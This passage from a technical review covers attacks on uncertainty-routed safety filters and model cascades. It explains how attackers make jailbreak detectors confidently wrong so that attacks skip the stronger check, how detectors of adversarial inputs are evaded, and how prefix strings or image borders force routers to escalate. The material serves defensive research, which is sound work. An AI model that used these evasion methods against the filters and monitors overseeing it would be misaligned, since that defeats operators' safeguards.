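Mamba caught 97.5% of the attacks when it examined every prompt, but wrongly flagged about 42 of the 100 benign ones. It may also have had an advantage over LightGBM, because the researchers used one version of Mamba for all the tests, and the training data for the familiar jailbreaks included all nine collections.

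These counts also give a rough measure of LightGBM's calibration. It assigned an attack probability below 35% to each prompt it confidently passed, yet about 95% of those prompts were attacks, a gap of at least 60 percentage points. The gap is large partly because 97% of the test prompts were attacks. If attacks made up 1% of traffic and LightGBM still confidently passed 60% of those attacks, its confident "benign" labels would be right more than 99% of the time, so it could look well calibrated while missing most attacks.

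An appendix by Majhi and colleagues suggests that the margin's width can matter for altered characters as well. F1 on the altered jailbreaks rose from 0.35 to 0.65 when the margin widened from 0.05 to 0.35, and the wider margin escalated 34% of prompts. These scores conflict with the 0.943 in the main results. The results would be consistent if the classifier in the appendix had been trained only on unaltered prompts, but Majhi and colleagues don't say so.

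The same appendix material includes a learned router trained on unaltered prompts. On familiar jailbreaks, it escalated 1.1% of prompts and had an F1 of 0.98, slightly better than a fixed band. On altered jailbreaks, it escalated only 0.4% and had an F1 of 0.31, compared with 7.3% and 0.39 for a fixed band with a margin of 0.10. The router sent fewer prompts to Mamba when LightGBM was making more mistakes.

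### Safety models with low entropy

An operator may also have to reset an entropy threshold after replacing a general-purpose language model with one trained for safety. In *ToolSafe*, Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026) studied models that judge whether an AI agent's next call to a tool, such as an email program, is safe. The average entropy of the tokens each model wrote while judging was much lower for safety models than for general-purpose ones. In a separate test, training the general-purpose model Qwen2.5-7B on labelled examples cut its entropy from 0.74 to 0.61.

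Lower entropy did not mean the judgements were reliable. ShieldAgent, a safety model built on Qwen2.5-7B, was more accurate than the original Qwen2.5-7B on all three test sets but was still wrong in 29% to 42% of cases. TS-Guard, which Mou and colleagues built on the same model, was wrong in 5% to 15%. Both had low entropy at the final verdict. A router with a threshold chosen for the original model would probably escalate fewer of ShieldAgent's judgements, even though many are wrong.

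Mou and colleagues don't compare the entropy of right and wrong verdicts, so we can't tell from their results whether a new threshold would separate the two. For ShieldAgent, the average entropy also covers all the text it writes before the verdict. An operator would need to measure the entropy of the verdict itself on labelled examples.

### What a statistical guarantee promises

Some methods choose a threshold that comes with a guarantee. Conformal risk control limits the average loss on new inputs. For a detector, the loss can be 1 for each missed attack and 0 for each one it catches. If the operator has n labelled attacks and wants to miss at most a share α on average, the method chooses a threshold at which

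(misses + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 99 attacks and a limit of 5%, the threshold may miss at most 4. The extra 1 in the formula accounts for the next attack, whose result is still unknown.

The promise applies to the average miss rate over all the samples an operator might have collected. If half of those samples led to a miss rate of 2% and the other half to 8%, the promise would hold, but half the operators would exceed the 5% limit. Uddin and colleagues aim for the stricter promise that the rate of bad substitutions exceeds α with probability at most δ. If δ is 10%, no more than one operator in ten should exceed the limit, though the promise doesn't limit how far they exceed it.

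The method counts how many bad substitutions each threshold would allow on a separate calibration set, then calculates an upper bound on the true rate of bad substitutions. Suppose 300 calibration inputs clear a threshold and none is a bad substitution. If the true rate were p, the chance of seeing none would be (1 − p)^300. This equals 10% when p is 0.76%, so the operator can be 90% confident that the true rate is no higher. With only 10 inputs and no bad substitutions, the bound would be 21%.

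The guarantee can't make a weak gate useful. Uddin and colleagues use the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classic result about statistical tests, to show that the best gate ranks inputs by how much more probable they are to be safe than unsafe. If a share π of all inputs is safe, a threshold can meet the limit only if

(share of safe inputs accepted) / (share of unsafe inputs accepted) ≥ (1 − π)(1 − α) / (πα)

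When 66% of inputs are safe and the limit is 20%, the gate has to accept safe inputs at about twice the rate of unsafe ones. With a limit of 1%, it has to accept them at 51 times the rate. If no threshold passes the test, the method sends no inputs to the simple model.

The way the method searches for a threshold is also a problem. It starts with the most permissive threshold and stops at the first that passes. Each unsafe threshold has a small chance of passing by luck, so trying many of them can push the total risk of accepting one above δ. Uddin and colleagues justify the search by a standard rule for testing hypotheses in a fixed order, but that rule stops at the first failure. Starting with the strictest threshold and loosening it until one fails would follow the rule. Violations did stay under control in their experiments, which used tables of numerical data and no attacks.

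For a security system, a useful guarantee has to limit the share of attacks missed, rather than the share of all requests labelled wrongly. If 10 of 100,000 requests are attacks, a detector that misses all of them wrongly labels only 0.01% of requests "benign", which easily satisfies a 1% limit on wrong labels. To limit missed attacks, the operator needs a few hundred labelled attacks that resemble future ones.

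An attacker can make live traffic stop resembling the calibration set by sending one message many times. Suppose a gate passes 30,000 requests, of which 150 (0.5%) are attacks. If someone finds an attack that the gate passes and sends it 3,000 times, attacks rise to 9.5% of the requests it passes, with no change to the gate or its threshold. The calibration set was a fair sample only of the earlier traffic.

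The resemblance can also fail when attackers write in a new style. In tests by Majhi and colleagues, LightGBM missed about 4% of attacks from familiar sources and 74% of those from unfamiliar ones. A guarantee based on the familiar attacks would not have covered the unfamiliar ones.

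## Attacks that make a wrong answer look certain

An overconfidence attack changes an input to lower a model's uncertainty. If a system accepts the first detector's verdict whenever uncertainty is low, an attacker can keep an input from reaching the other detectors by making a wrong verdict look certain. Ordinary attacks sometimes make a wrong verdict look certain by accident, as the continued version of BIM did on colour photographs.

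### What the attacker is looking for

Suppose a cascade accepts the label "benign" whenever the uncertainty U(x) is below a threshold τ. The attacker starts with an attack x and looks for a change δ that solves this problem:

minimise U(x + δ), subject to label(x + δ) = "benign" and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here ‖δ‖ is the size of the change and ε is its limit. The attacker succeeds if the result is below τ. For text, the change has no size limit, but the altered message must still have its harmful effect.

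Attacks that the detector is already unsure about are usually the easiest to turn into confident wrong answers. If the escalation band runs from 0.11 to 0.89, its lower edge is at log-odds of −2.1. An attack that scores 0.4 has log-odds of −0.4, so the attacker has to lower the log-odds by 1.7 to get below the band. For an attack that scores 0.95, the attacker has to lower them by 5.0.

Adding an uncertainty check makes the attacker's task harder, but often not by much. The model computes its label and its uncertainty from the same features, so the uncertainty is not an independent check on the label. In the logistic example, pushing the score far enough past the boundary also lowered the entropy. Dropout passes share most of their weights, so a change that moves one pass towards "benign" tends to move the others too.

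A small calculation shows what a less closely tied signal costs the attacker. For small changes, treat the detector's score and the signal as two weighted sums of the pixels, and let ρ be the cosine of the angle between the two sets of weights. If the attacker needs a change of length d to move the score, moving it equally far while holding the signal constant takes a change of length

d / √(1 − ρ²)

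When ρ is 0, the signal doesn't increase the size of the change an attacker has to make. When ρ is 0.5, the change has to be 15% larger, and when ρ is 0.9, it has to be 2.3 times as large. A signal therefore protects the system only if moving the score almost inevitably moves the signal too, and the signal doesn't fall again when the score moves further, as entropy does.

### The effect on 100,000 requests

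In the earlier example, the first detector was confidently right about 800 attacks, uncertain about 150 and confidently wrong about 50, and the cascade caught 935. If attackers make the first detector confidently wrong about the 150 uncertain attacks as well, the cascade catches 800. The strong detector still examines the 4,950 benign requests in the band, but no attacks reach it, so even a perfect one would leave the total at 800.

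The operator would see escalated requests fall only from 5,100 to 4,950 and average compute only from 6.1 units to 5.95. Ordinary variation in traffic could easily hide changes this small. The 800 figure could fall further, since an attacker with a larger limit on δ can also convert some of the attacks that the first detector used to catch with confidence.

### Ten detectors that failed in 2017

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner tested ten published detectors of adversarial images. Three used a second neural network, and the others used statistics, blurring or randomness. Six performed much worse than their designers had believed, even against an attacker who didn't know they existed. Against an attacker who knew exactly how they worked, five of the ten added no protection, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images.

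The gap between the tests can be large, as it was for two of the detectors. One was the classifier itself, retrained with an extra label for adversarial images, and the other was a separate network trained to tell adversarial images from normal ones.

| Detector, on handwritten digits | Detected when the attacker was unaware | Attack success with full knowledge | Average change to the image |
|---|---|---|---|
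| None | – | – | 2.05 |
| Additional label | 98.5% | 100% | 2.26 |
| Separate network | 98% | 100% | 2.31 |

The attacker had to change the image by only 10% to 13% more to defeat both the classifier and the detector. On small colour photographs, the increase was less than 5%.

One of the ten defences was the dropout detector of Feinman and colleagues. Ledda, Angioni and colleagues (2023) summarise its results on small colour photographs in *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*. A threshold on the variance between dropout passes caught 96% of adversarial images and wrongly flagged 1% of normal ones. An attack that also aimed to reduce this variance evaded the detector 98% of the time. The attack needed a notably large perturbation, although Carlini and Wagner report that the attacked photographs were not visibly different from the originals for any of the ten defences.

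Carlini and Wagner found that the most obvious formula for expressing the attacker's goal of fooling both models often made a defence look much stronger than it was. An attack may therefore fail only because the tester chose a poor formula.

### Low uncertainty from a different kind of model

Bayesian models might do better because they average over many plausible settings of their parameters to estimate the uncertainty in their predictions. Grosse, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings*, looked for the smallest change to an input that would make the model more than 95% confident in the wrong label without raising its uncertainty.

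The attacked model was a Gaussian process classifier, which predicts from an input's similarity to the training examples. Its uncertainty changes smoothly, which makes the attacker's search easier. The tasks were spam filtering and four two-class image problems, such as telling a handwritten 3 from an 8. The attack succeeded on every input, though the confidence often ended just below the target, at about 0.948.

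Requiring low uncertainty as well as high confidence meant at most slightly larger changes to the input. The average change per feature rose from 0.006 to 0.008 on spam and from 0.029 to 0.030 on the 3s and 8s, and stayed at 0.053 on the 1s and 9s. The two attacks still produced slightly different inputs, so Grosse and colleagues conclude that the classifier uses slightly different features for confidence and for uncertainty. In the calculation above, this means ρ was small enough for the attacker to satisfy both conditions with little extra change.

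They then gave the altered inputs to Bayesian neural networks that the attack had never used. These networks had high confidence and low uncertainty on many of the inputs they got wrong, and low confidence on some they got right. On inputs from Carlini and Wagner's attack, made for an ordinary network, uncertainty was still generally higher for wrong answers. This difference suggests that testing with attacks made for ordinary networks can greatly overstate how reliable Bayesian uncertainty is under attack.

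The tasks were small, however, with two labels each and only 750 training examples for the Gaussian process. The evidence for the transfer to other networks also comes from histograms rather than a detection rate at a fixed threshold.

### Leaving the label alone

An attacker can also disrupt routing without changing any predicted label. In *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (2021), Galil and El-Yaniv attacked classifiers that can decline to answer. Their attack raises the model's confidence in wrong answers and lowers it in right ones. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues, 2024) credits them with the first attack on the uncertainty measure itself.

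Suppose a detector labels 95 of 100 messages correctly, with an entropy of about 0.1 for right answers and 0.6 for wrong ones. A strong detector that is always right checks the five most uncertain messages, so the system gets all 100 right. If an attack lowers the entropy of the five wrong answers to 0.1 and raises that of five right answers to 0.6, the strong detector checks those five right answers instead, and the system gets only 95 right. The first detector's accuracy is still 95%, so an operator who tracks only that accuracy won't notice the attack.

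This attack requires knowing which answers are wrong. Someone who writes a malicious input knows that "benign" is the wrong label for it, so the requirement, which Ledda and colleagues treat as a limitation, matters little against a security filter. If the filter already predicts "benign" but with high uncertainty, the attacker only has to lower the uncertainty.

Ledda and colleagues (2023) named these attacks and removed the need to know the right label. An overconfidence attack lowers uncertainty whether or not the answer is right, so the system accepts answers it should have checked. An underconfidence attack raises uncertainty and creates needless work. They tested only overconfidence attacks.

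They compared three aims on small colour photographs:

- make the predictions of the different passes or networks agree
- move the average prediction towards the most likely wrong label
- move the average prediction towards whichever label is already the most likely

The third aim worked best, reducing both entropy and variance without lowering accuracy. With the second, uncertainty rose as the image crossed the boundary and then fell, consistent with the curve Tuna and colleagues measured. When a filter is likely to flag an attack, however, only the second aim helps the attacker, because the third would make the filter more certain of the right answer.

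With changes of at most 8/255 per pixel, the variance of a five-network ensemble fell to about 0.000001. The variance of a network trained with dropout started at a similar level and fell to about 0.0001. Ledda and colleagues were surprised that the ensemble was the least robust method, since researchers generally regard ensembles as more accurate. They suggest that using more than five networks might help but didn't test this.

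They also mixed 600 photographs from familiar categories with 900 from categories the networks had not learned, and attacked only the unfamiliar ones. As the permitted change grew, the networks began to reject familiar photographs before unfamiliar ones. A router that sends the most uncertain inputs to a stronger detector would then send the wrong group.

In segmentation, a network labels every pixel of an image, for example as "person" or "background". Uncertainty is normally high along the edges of objects, where the label changes. An attack that made the passes agree lowered uncertainty overall but left much of it along the edges. An attack that pushed every pixel towards "background", the most common label, removed the edges and most of the uncertainty. A doctor who checks only the uncertain parts of a tumour outline would have no reason to look at such a result. Ledda and colleagues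 illustrate these attacks with two photographs rather than reporting how often they work across a test set.

### A network that was harder to fool

The main evidence on the other side comes from Malinin and Gales, who tested two versions of their Prior Network, which outputs a distribution over possible predictions. One was trained only on photographs, and the other was also trained on images altered by a one-step attack.

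Here, an attack counts as successful only if it changes the label and also avoids detection, which is stricter than scoring the two separately. Attackers who ignored the detector had success rates above 90% for small changes against both the plain network and the dropout network. The rate reached 80% against the first Prior Network but only 15% against the version trained on altered images.

Malinin and Gales then designed an attack to evade detection. Entropy doesn't depend on which label has which probability, so a prediction of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 has the same entropy as one of 0.08, 0.90 and 0.02. The attacker therefore tries to swap the probabilities of the two most likely labels. For a Prior Network, the attacker tries to swap the corresponding values in the network's distribution over predictions.

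The attack reached its chosen label almost every time on the plain network, but only 45% of the time on the first Prior Network and 40% on the second. It also needed far more steps on the Prior Networks. The AUROC of their detectors fell by only about 10 percentage points. Attacks made for one network and used on another failed for every type of model.

These encouraging results don't show that a well-informed attacker would do badly. The attack that ignored detection succeeded up to 80% of the time against the first Prior Network, while the one designed to evade detection produced its target label in only 45% of cases. The tests differ in the size of the change to the input and in whether the attacker needed a particular label, but someone who knows the defence can always use the simpler attack. The evasive attack was also designed to reproduce a whole distribution, although a wrong label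 and an uncertainty below the threshold would have been enough.

Ledda and colleagues later attacked DUQ, another network that measures uncertainty in one pass. DUQ bases its uncertainty on an input's distance from a central point for each label. On familiar photographs, moving an image close to a wrong label's central point both changed the label DUQ gave it and lowered the uncertainty. DUQ is a different design from a Prior Network, so this result doesn't refute Malinin and Gales, who themselves called for tests with stronger attacks.

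### Training on attacked examples

Adversarial training includes attacked examples in the training data. At each step, the designer searches for changes to the inputs that increase the model's loss, then adjusts the model to reduce that loss. The method is meant to keep attacks from changing the predicted labels, but Ledda and colleagues (2024) argue that it also protects the model's uncertainty estimates.

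Their argument covers two labels. Suppose the true probability of a label is z, and an attacker can shift the model's probability by at most β. At the point where further training brings no improvement, the model gives the label a probability of

α = z − β(2z − 1)

If z is 0.9 and β is 0.1, the model outputs 0.82. It is underconfident, so an attacker who wants very low entropy has to raise its confidence by more.

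The formula can also be written as α − 0.5 = (1 − 2β)(z − 0.5). If β is the same for every input and below 0.5, training shrinks every probability towards 0.5 by the same factor and leaves the ranking of inputs unchanged. An operator who escalates the most uncertain 5% would then set a higher entropy threshold, which would cancel the extra uncertainty the attacker has to remove. Higher entropy therefore gives no protection by itself, and any benefit must come from narrowing the range over which the attacker can move the uncertainty.

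Ledda and colleagues measured that range for 23 adversarially trained classifiers, using 8,000 images from each of two collections. For each image, they ran one attack to raise the entropy as far as possible and another to lower it. They call the difference the uncertainty span.

| Images | Classifiers | Limit per pixel | Average span (nats) | Maximum possible entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
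| Small colour photographs, 10 labels | 14 | 8/255 | 0.34 to 0.92 | 2.30 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 labels | 8 | 4/255 | 1.35 to 2.27 | 6.91 |

The table leaves out a 15th classifier for the small photographs, with a span of 0.15, because its gradients are a poor guide for attacks. Ledda and colleagues mark its result as unreliable. The reward-trained networks of Zou and colleagues have the same problem with gradients.

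A span of 0.34 could still move an input across an entropy threshold if the input's entropy started near it. The span measures how far an attack can move the entropy, whether or not the label changes, and a separate figure measures how often attacks change the label. An attacker trying to get past a filter wants the model to be both wrong and certain, and neither figure gives the share of inputs where an attacker can achieve both.

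Ledda and colleagues ran a test that comes closer to routing. They mixed 8,000 familiar photographs with 800 unfamiliar images, lowered the predictive entropy of the unfamiliar ones, and measured how well entropy still separated the two groups. One of the six classifiers they used behaved very differently from the other five.

| AUROC of entropy | No attack | Limit of 4/255 | Limit of 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
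| New categories of photograph, five classifiers | 0.82 to 0.84 | 0.74 to 0.77 | 0.64 to 0.68 |
| New categories of photograph, sixth classifier | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| Handwritten digits, five classifiers | 0.60 to 0.78 | 0.57 to 0.76 | 0.54 to 0.75 |
| Handwritten digits, sixth classifier | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.91 |

Adversarial training kept the signal from collapsing in most cases but protected it only partially, whereas the undefended networks in the 2023 tests rejected familiar photographs before unfamiliar ones. At a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar photographs, five classifiers accepted 51% to 60% of photographs from new categories before the attack and 69% to 78% after it. The sixth went from 70% to 100%, although it had kept 64% accuracy under ordinary attacks, about as much as several of the others. An operator therefore can't assume that a model's uncertainty will withstand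 attack because its labels do.

The journal version, *On the robustness of adversarial training against uncertainty attacks*, published online in October 2025, adds a segmentation test. The average span was 2.64 nats for an ordinary network and 0.25 for an adversarially trained one, out of a maximum of 3.04. The networks have different architectures, so training may not account for the whole difference, but its direction agrees with the other results.

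All of this evidence concerns images, where a limit on how much each pixel can change defines what the model should resist. The designer of a message filter first has to decide which rewordings count as the same attack. The study also leaves out measures of disagreement, such as mutual information, because the available robust classifiers each make only one prediction.

### Separate models and additional signals

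An operator could compute the uncertainty signal with a separate model. The attacker then has to fool both models and can learn less about the second from the internals of the first. But the separate network in the 2017 tests failed completely when the attacker had its parameters, so a separate model helps only to the extent that the attacker lacks access to it or the two models make different errors.

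Results differ on whether attacks work when the attacker has no access to the target model. Malinin and Gales found that attacks made to evade one network didn't evade another, but Grosse and colleagues found that attacks on a Gaussian process often left a Bayesian neural network wrong and certain. The tasks, models and attacks all differed, so it's hard to say which result an operator should expect.

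Even if few altered inputs transfer, an attacker who can try repeatedly may succeed. If one altered input in ten fools the separate model and the attempts are independent, an attacker needs ten attempts on average. The operator can make such attacks harder by limiting repeated attempts and not revealing which detector answered, but this protection does not come from the uncertainty signal.

Attacks have also defeated combinations of signals in experiments. Grosse and colleagues satisfied a confidence condition and an uncertainty condition together with almost no extra effort. In the simplified calculation, three signals with unrelated weights, each with ρ = 0.5, would double the length of the change the attacker needs. A designer should therefore look for signals that are each hard to separate from the detector's error, since adding many signals that an attacker can easily hold constant helps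 little.

Malinin and Gales suggest flagging inputs with unusually low uncertainty as well as those with unusually high uncertainty. This would catch an attacker who drives entropy towards zero. But their own swapped-probability attack is designed to leave entropy unchanged, so the rule would miss it whenever it did so. The rule would also send many clear, harmless inputs for checking. They did not measure how well the rule performs.

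### Checking confident verdicts at random

A random audit sends the strong detector a fixed share of the messages that the first detector confidently labels "benign". Its main advantage is that an attacker who can change a message's uncertainty still cannot change the chance that the audit selects it. None of the studies above measured this defence.

After the attack in the 100,000-request example, about 94,250 requests have confident "benign" verdicts, and 200 of them are attacks. Auditing 1% of these verdicts means checking about 940 requests, which adds 0.94 units of compute per request. On average, the audit checks two attacks and catches 1.8, so it barely improves protection.

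The audit is more useful as an alarm. It has about an 84% chance of catching at least one of the 200 attacks, compared with 36% when only the original 50 were confidently misclassified. But if the strong detector wrongly flags 2% of benign requests, the audit produces about 19 false alarms, and a person has to review them to find the one or two real attacks. If the 100,000 requests included ten attacks instead of 1,000, the audit would rarely find any.

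The audit also depends on the strong detector recognising an attack that fooled the first one. If the altered message fools both, the audit misses it even when random selection sends it to the strong detector. An operator can reduce this risk by having people examine part of the sample.

### What an adaptive test has to include

A test of a routed system should count an attack as successful only when the final verdict is wrong, after any escalation. Measuring the detector's errors and the router's errors separately can hide the cases where both fail together. Beyond that, the tests above point to several requirements:

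- The attacker knows the uncertainty signal, the threshold and the routing rule, and the goal includes all of them.
- The test recalculates the route whenever the input changes, since a change can send the input to a different detector.
- The tester tries more than one formula for the goal and runs the search until it stops improving.
- Some attacks don't depend on the model's gradients, because unhelpful gradients can make a weak defence look strong.
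- The attacker gets as many attempts as a real one would have, and the results include simpler attacks whenever these work better.

Several recent routing systems lack such a test, including those of Abouzaid and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, Jung and Lau, and Dymond and colleagues. Their reported savings and accuracies may hold for ordinary inputs, but they don't measure how the systems would perform against someone who targets the router.

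Published tests of language-model safety filters have also found that attackers who know which signal a filter uses can often get past it. The bounty programme that Cunningham and colleagues describe came closer to an adaptive test than the routing studies did, because people attacked the complete cascade and could change their approach after each failure. Its results cover the whole system, including the chatbot's own training, so they can't show how much of the protection came from the probe's score.

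## Attacks that make ordinary inputs look uncertain

What Ledda and colleagues call an underconfidence attack raises a model's uncertainty so that the system escalates or rejects inputs it could have handled at once. The first detector may still label all these inputs correctly, but the attack harms the service because the operator pays for extra computation and other users wait longer. If people examine the escalated inputs, the review queue also fills up.

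### What extra escalations cost

The cascade in the earlier example escalates 5,100 of 100,000 requests and uses an average of 6.1 units of compute per request. If half of all requests escalate, the average rises to 1 + 0.5 × 100 = 51 units, more than eight times as much. If every request escalates, the average is 101 units, slightly more than running the strong detector on everything. If human reviewers handle the escalated requests instead and spend two minutes on each, 5,100 requests take 170 hours and 50,000 take about 1,670.

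An attacker can add a lot of compute well before half of the traffic escalates. If someone sends 5,000 additional requests that all escalate, traffic grows by 5%, but total compute grows by 83%, from 610,000 units to 1,115,000. To make half of all requests escalate this way, the attacker would have to send about 90,000, nearly as many as everyone else combined. The share could also reach half if many ordinary users adopted the same method because each benefited from it.

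The more compute a cascade normally saves, the more an attacker can add by making it escalate every request. Escalating everything multiplies the compute by about 17 in this example, but would only double it if the cascade already escalated half of its requests.

### Users who want the better model, and saboteurs

*Rerouting LLM Routers* (Shafran, Schuster and colleagues, 2025) describes two motives for pushing requests to a stronger model. The first is to get the strong model's answers at a lower price. Suppose an application charges X dollars per query, while using its strong model directly costs Y dollars, which is more than X. The application can charge only X because a weaker model answers most queries. A user who forces every query to the strong model saves Y − X dollars per query. The second motive is sabotage, in which the attacker wants to raise the operator's costs.

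The user has a harder task than the saboteur, because the strong model still has to understand the question and answer it well. The saboteur can send any input that gets escalated to the strong model, including naturally hard questions, and may not need an adversarial perturbation. *RerouteGuard* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also considers a saboteur who intercepts other people's queries and adds text to them, so that those people pay the extra costs.

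Someone who sends a harmless message to a security filter gains nothing from having a stronger detector read it, so sabotage is the only motive for these attacks that directly applies to filters. But a flood of harmless messages that produce high uncertainty can also help an attacker whose own message would otherwise have reached the stronger detector. The experiments below test systems that classify images or answer questions, so they show how easily an attacker can raise the uncertainty signal, but not how well a security filter would withstand the attack.

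### The early case: networks with several exits

Early-exit networks, like the one Dymond and colleagues built, stop as soon as an exit is confident enough. Hong, Kaya and colleagues (2020) tested in *A Panda?* whether an attacker could keep images from exiting early. Their attack, DeepSloth, changes an image slightly so that every exit spreads its probability more evenly over the labels. This raises the entropy and lowers the maximum probability, so the attack suits networks that use either measure to decide when to stop.

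Hong and colleagues rated how well a network uses its early exits with a score from 0 to 1. A score of 0 means that no image leaves early, and a score near 1 means that most leave almost immediately. DeepSloth lowered this score by 90% to 100%. It also made responses take 1.5 to 5 times as long when a small device ran the first part of the network and a remote server ran the rest. A single perturbation reused on many images lowered the score by only 5% to 45%.

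Attacks meant to cause wrong labels usually didn't slow the networks down. One of them cut MobileNet's accuracy from 87% to 3% but raised its early-exit value from 0.83 to 0.93, so the network gave wrong answers sooner. An operator who tests a cascade only against attacks that cause errors could miss its weakness to attacks that cause delay. Adversarial training gave only limited protection against DeepSloth.

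Some language models with several exits stop when consecutive exits agree, rather than when one exit is confident. The survey *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025) describes an attack called SAME that adapts DeepSloth to these models and also tries to make the exits disagree.

### One image border and three confidence measures

In a cascade of separate models, the attacker may not know which uncertainty signal the operator uses. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested whether this protects the operator in *Forced Deferral*. Their cascades answer multiple-choice questions about images. A small model answers first, and a larger one takes over if the small model's confidence is below a threshold. They used two pairs of models, one from Google's Gemma 4 family and one from Alibaba's Qwen3-VL.

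The attack shrinks the original picture and adds a patterned border 16 pixels wide, making a final image of 448 by 448 pixels. The border covers about 14% of this image but hides none of the picture. Liu and colleagues trained each border once and then reused it on new images and questions. During training, they had access to the small model's probabilities but did not use the cascade's confidence measure or threshold.

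They tested the border against three measures. Answer probability is the probability of the first token the model writes, normally the letter of its answer. Inverse perplexity is the geometric mean of the probabilities of all the tokens in the response. The third measure is how many words five sampled responses share. The table gives the averages on MMMU, a set of questions from many academic subjects.

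| Confidence measure | Gemma, clean | Gemma, with border | Qwen, clean | Qwen, with border |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | 0.87 | 0.04 | 0.73 | 0.09 |
| Inverse perplexity | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Overlap of five responses | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.24 |

The average understates the fall in overlap because it includes each response compared with itself, so it can't go below 0.20. Without those comparisons, the overlap for Qwen falls from about 0.35 to 0.05.

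One border could reduce confidence on all three measures because they all depend on the same next-token probabilities. Liu and colleagues trained the border to make those probabilities more even while keeping their order. For example, if the small model gives three possible answers probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, flattening them with a temperature of 3 gives about 0.58, 0.26 and 0.16. The drop in the top answer's probability lowers the geometric mean. The chance that two sampled answers match falls from 0.82 to 0.43, and the entropy rises from 0.54 to 1.39 bits. An operator therefore gains little protection by replacing one of these measures with another or requiring all three to show high confidence.

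Adding the border to the image made the cascades send nearly all questions to the larger model at most threshold settings, even when the operator had meant to escalate only a small share. Blurring the image had almost no effect, and a written instruction to reconsider the answer had a moderate effect. A border trained on one set of questions also worked on two other sets.

The user also got better answers. With thresholds on answer probability set to escalate 10% of ordinary questions, accuracy on MMMU rose from 40% to 55% with Gemma and from 42% to 60% with Qwen. Across both model families and three sets of questions, accuracy rose by 6 to 18 percentage points. The smallest set had only 117 test questions, and the other two had 910 and 2,017.

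These results depend on the attacker having access to the small model or a closely related one. Liu and colleagues varied the larger model and the questions, but they used the same small model they had trained the border on. An attacker who doesn't know the small model could be much less successful.

### Routers that choose before any model answers

Shafran and colleagues attacked routers that read a query and predict whether it needs the strong model. They used four open-source routers, ranging from one that compares the query with past queries to a fine-tuned language model, and set each to send about half of the queries to the strong model. The attack adds a short, usually meaningless string of tokens to the front of the query, and the same string works on many queries.

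The main measure is the upgrade rate, the share of queries meant for the weak model that go to the strong one after the attacker adds a string to them. When the attacker had full knowledge of the router, the average upgrade rate was between 73% and 100% across the four routers and three sets of questions. When Shafran and colleagues made the string for one router and used it on another, the rate on one of these sets ranged from 16% to 82%. Telling the router to treat the query as complex didn't work well.

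How much the user benefits depends on how much better the strong model is. On school mathematics problems, where it was much better, accuracy rose from 44–50% to 63–67%. On open-ended questions, where the two models were similar, the operator paid more for answers that were about as good as before.

The attack's results varied widely on commercial routers, whose internals it could not access. With Unify, the upgrade rate was 79% to 91% and the total cost rose by a factor of 1.7. With NotDiamond, the upgrade rate was at most 21%, and only 13% to 16% with a different strong model. With OpenRouter, 9 of the 40 strings moved every query to a more expensive model, raising the cost more than eightfold, while the other 31 had no effect. An attacker would need to find only one of the nine. These tests used 72 questions, and the companies may have changed their routers since.

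On the mathematics problems, a perplexity filter with a threshold of 55 caught 97% of the altered queries for one router and wrongly flagged 3% of normal ones. Shafran and colleagues then looked for strings with ordinary perplexity, and the same threshold caught none of the new altered queries. Evading the filter weakened the attack, but it still got the user the better model most of the time. The upgrade rate fell from 98% to 70% for that router, and from 100% to 66% for another router on a different set of questions.

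### Cascades with a separate decision model

In many language-model cascades, a separate small model reads the question and the first answer, then decides whether to stop or escalate. Sun, Chen and Li (2026), in *When Efficiency Backfires*, attacked cascades of this kind, studying 33 configurations built from 12 language models on nine datasets. Their attack adds text to the end of a request to affect both the first answer and the decision to escalate. An attacker can aim either to make the cascade stop early with a wrong answer or to make it escalate.

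In the setting that favours escalation, token use rose by up to 148.9% and running time by up to 108.9%. On three text-classification datasets with full reported results, token use rose by 38% to 67% and accuracy fell by 3.5 to 15 percentage points. Because accuracy falls, the attack is more useful to a saboteur than to a user who wants good answers.

These increases are small compared with the factor of 17 in the 100,000-request example because these cascades already escalated often. In one configuration, the small model used 0.51 units per request, the large model 25.19 and the whole cascade 10.37, so escalating every request could raise usage to only about 2.5 times normal. The increase could be much larger in a security cascade that normally escalates 5% of requests.

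Text made to attack one cascade also lowered accuracy on others. Sun and colleagues write that it harmed efficiency too, but their main transfer tests don't show this. Those tests used the setting that favours wrong answers, and the cost of the attacked cascades fell by 14% to 57%.

### When escalations exceed capacity

An operator can limit compute use by capping the number of escalations. Suppose the cap is 6,000 of the 100,000 requests, slightly more than the strong detector normally receives. Average compute then cannot exceed 7 units, but the operator has to decide how to handle requests that would exceed the cap.

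Suppose an attack raises escalations to 50,000, including the usual 150 attacks that the first detector is uncertain about. If the system picks 6,000 of these requests at random, the strong detector examines 12% of the requests, including about 18 of the 150 attacks, and catches about 16. That leaves 44,000 requests, including about 132 attacks.

| What happens to the overflow | Attacks caught, out of 1,000 | Effect on benign requests |
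|---|---|---|
| Let through | 816 | None |
| Blocked | 948 | About 43,900 refused |
| Held until examined | 935, eventually | About 43,900 delayed |

Letting the overflow through means missing 119 of the 935 attacks that the cascade normally catches. It also gives anyone whose attack looks uncertain a reason to start a flood, since the attack then has an 88% chance of passing unexamined. Blocking the overflow catches more attacks than usual but denies service to 44% of users, which may be what a saboteur wants. Holding requests only postpones the choice. If the 100,000 requests arrive in one day, the strong detector needs more than a week to clear the backlog, and another backlog arrives the next day.

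The operator could also use the first detector's label for the overflow. If it labelled half of the 132 remaining attacks correctly, the total would be 882. Some benign requests would also be refused, though probably far fewer than if the system blocked everything. This is a reasonable compromise if the first detector is fairly accurate inside the band. Every cap implies some rule for the overflow, even if it is only the default behaviour of an overloaded server, so the operator has to choose one before an attack.

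### Which defences help

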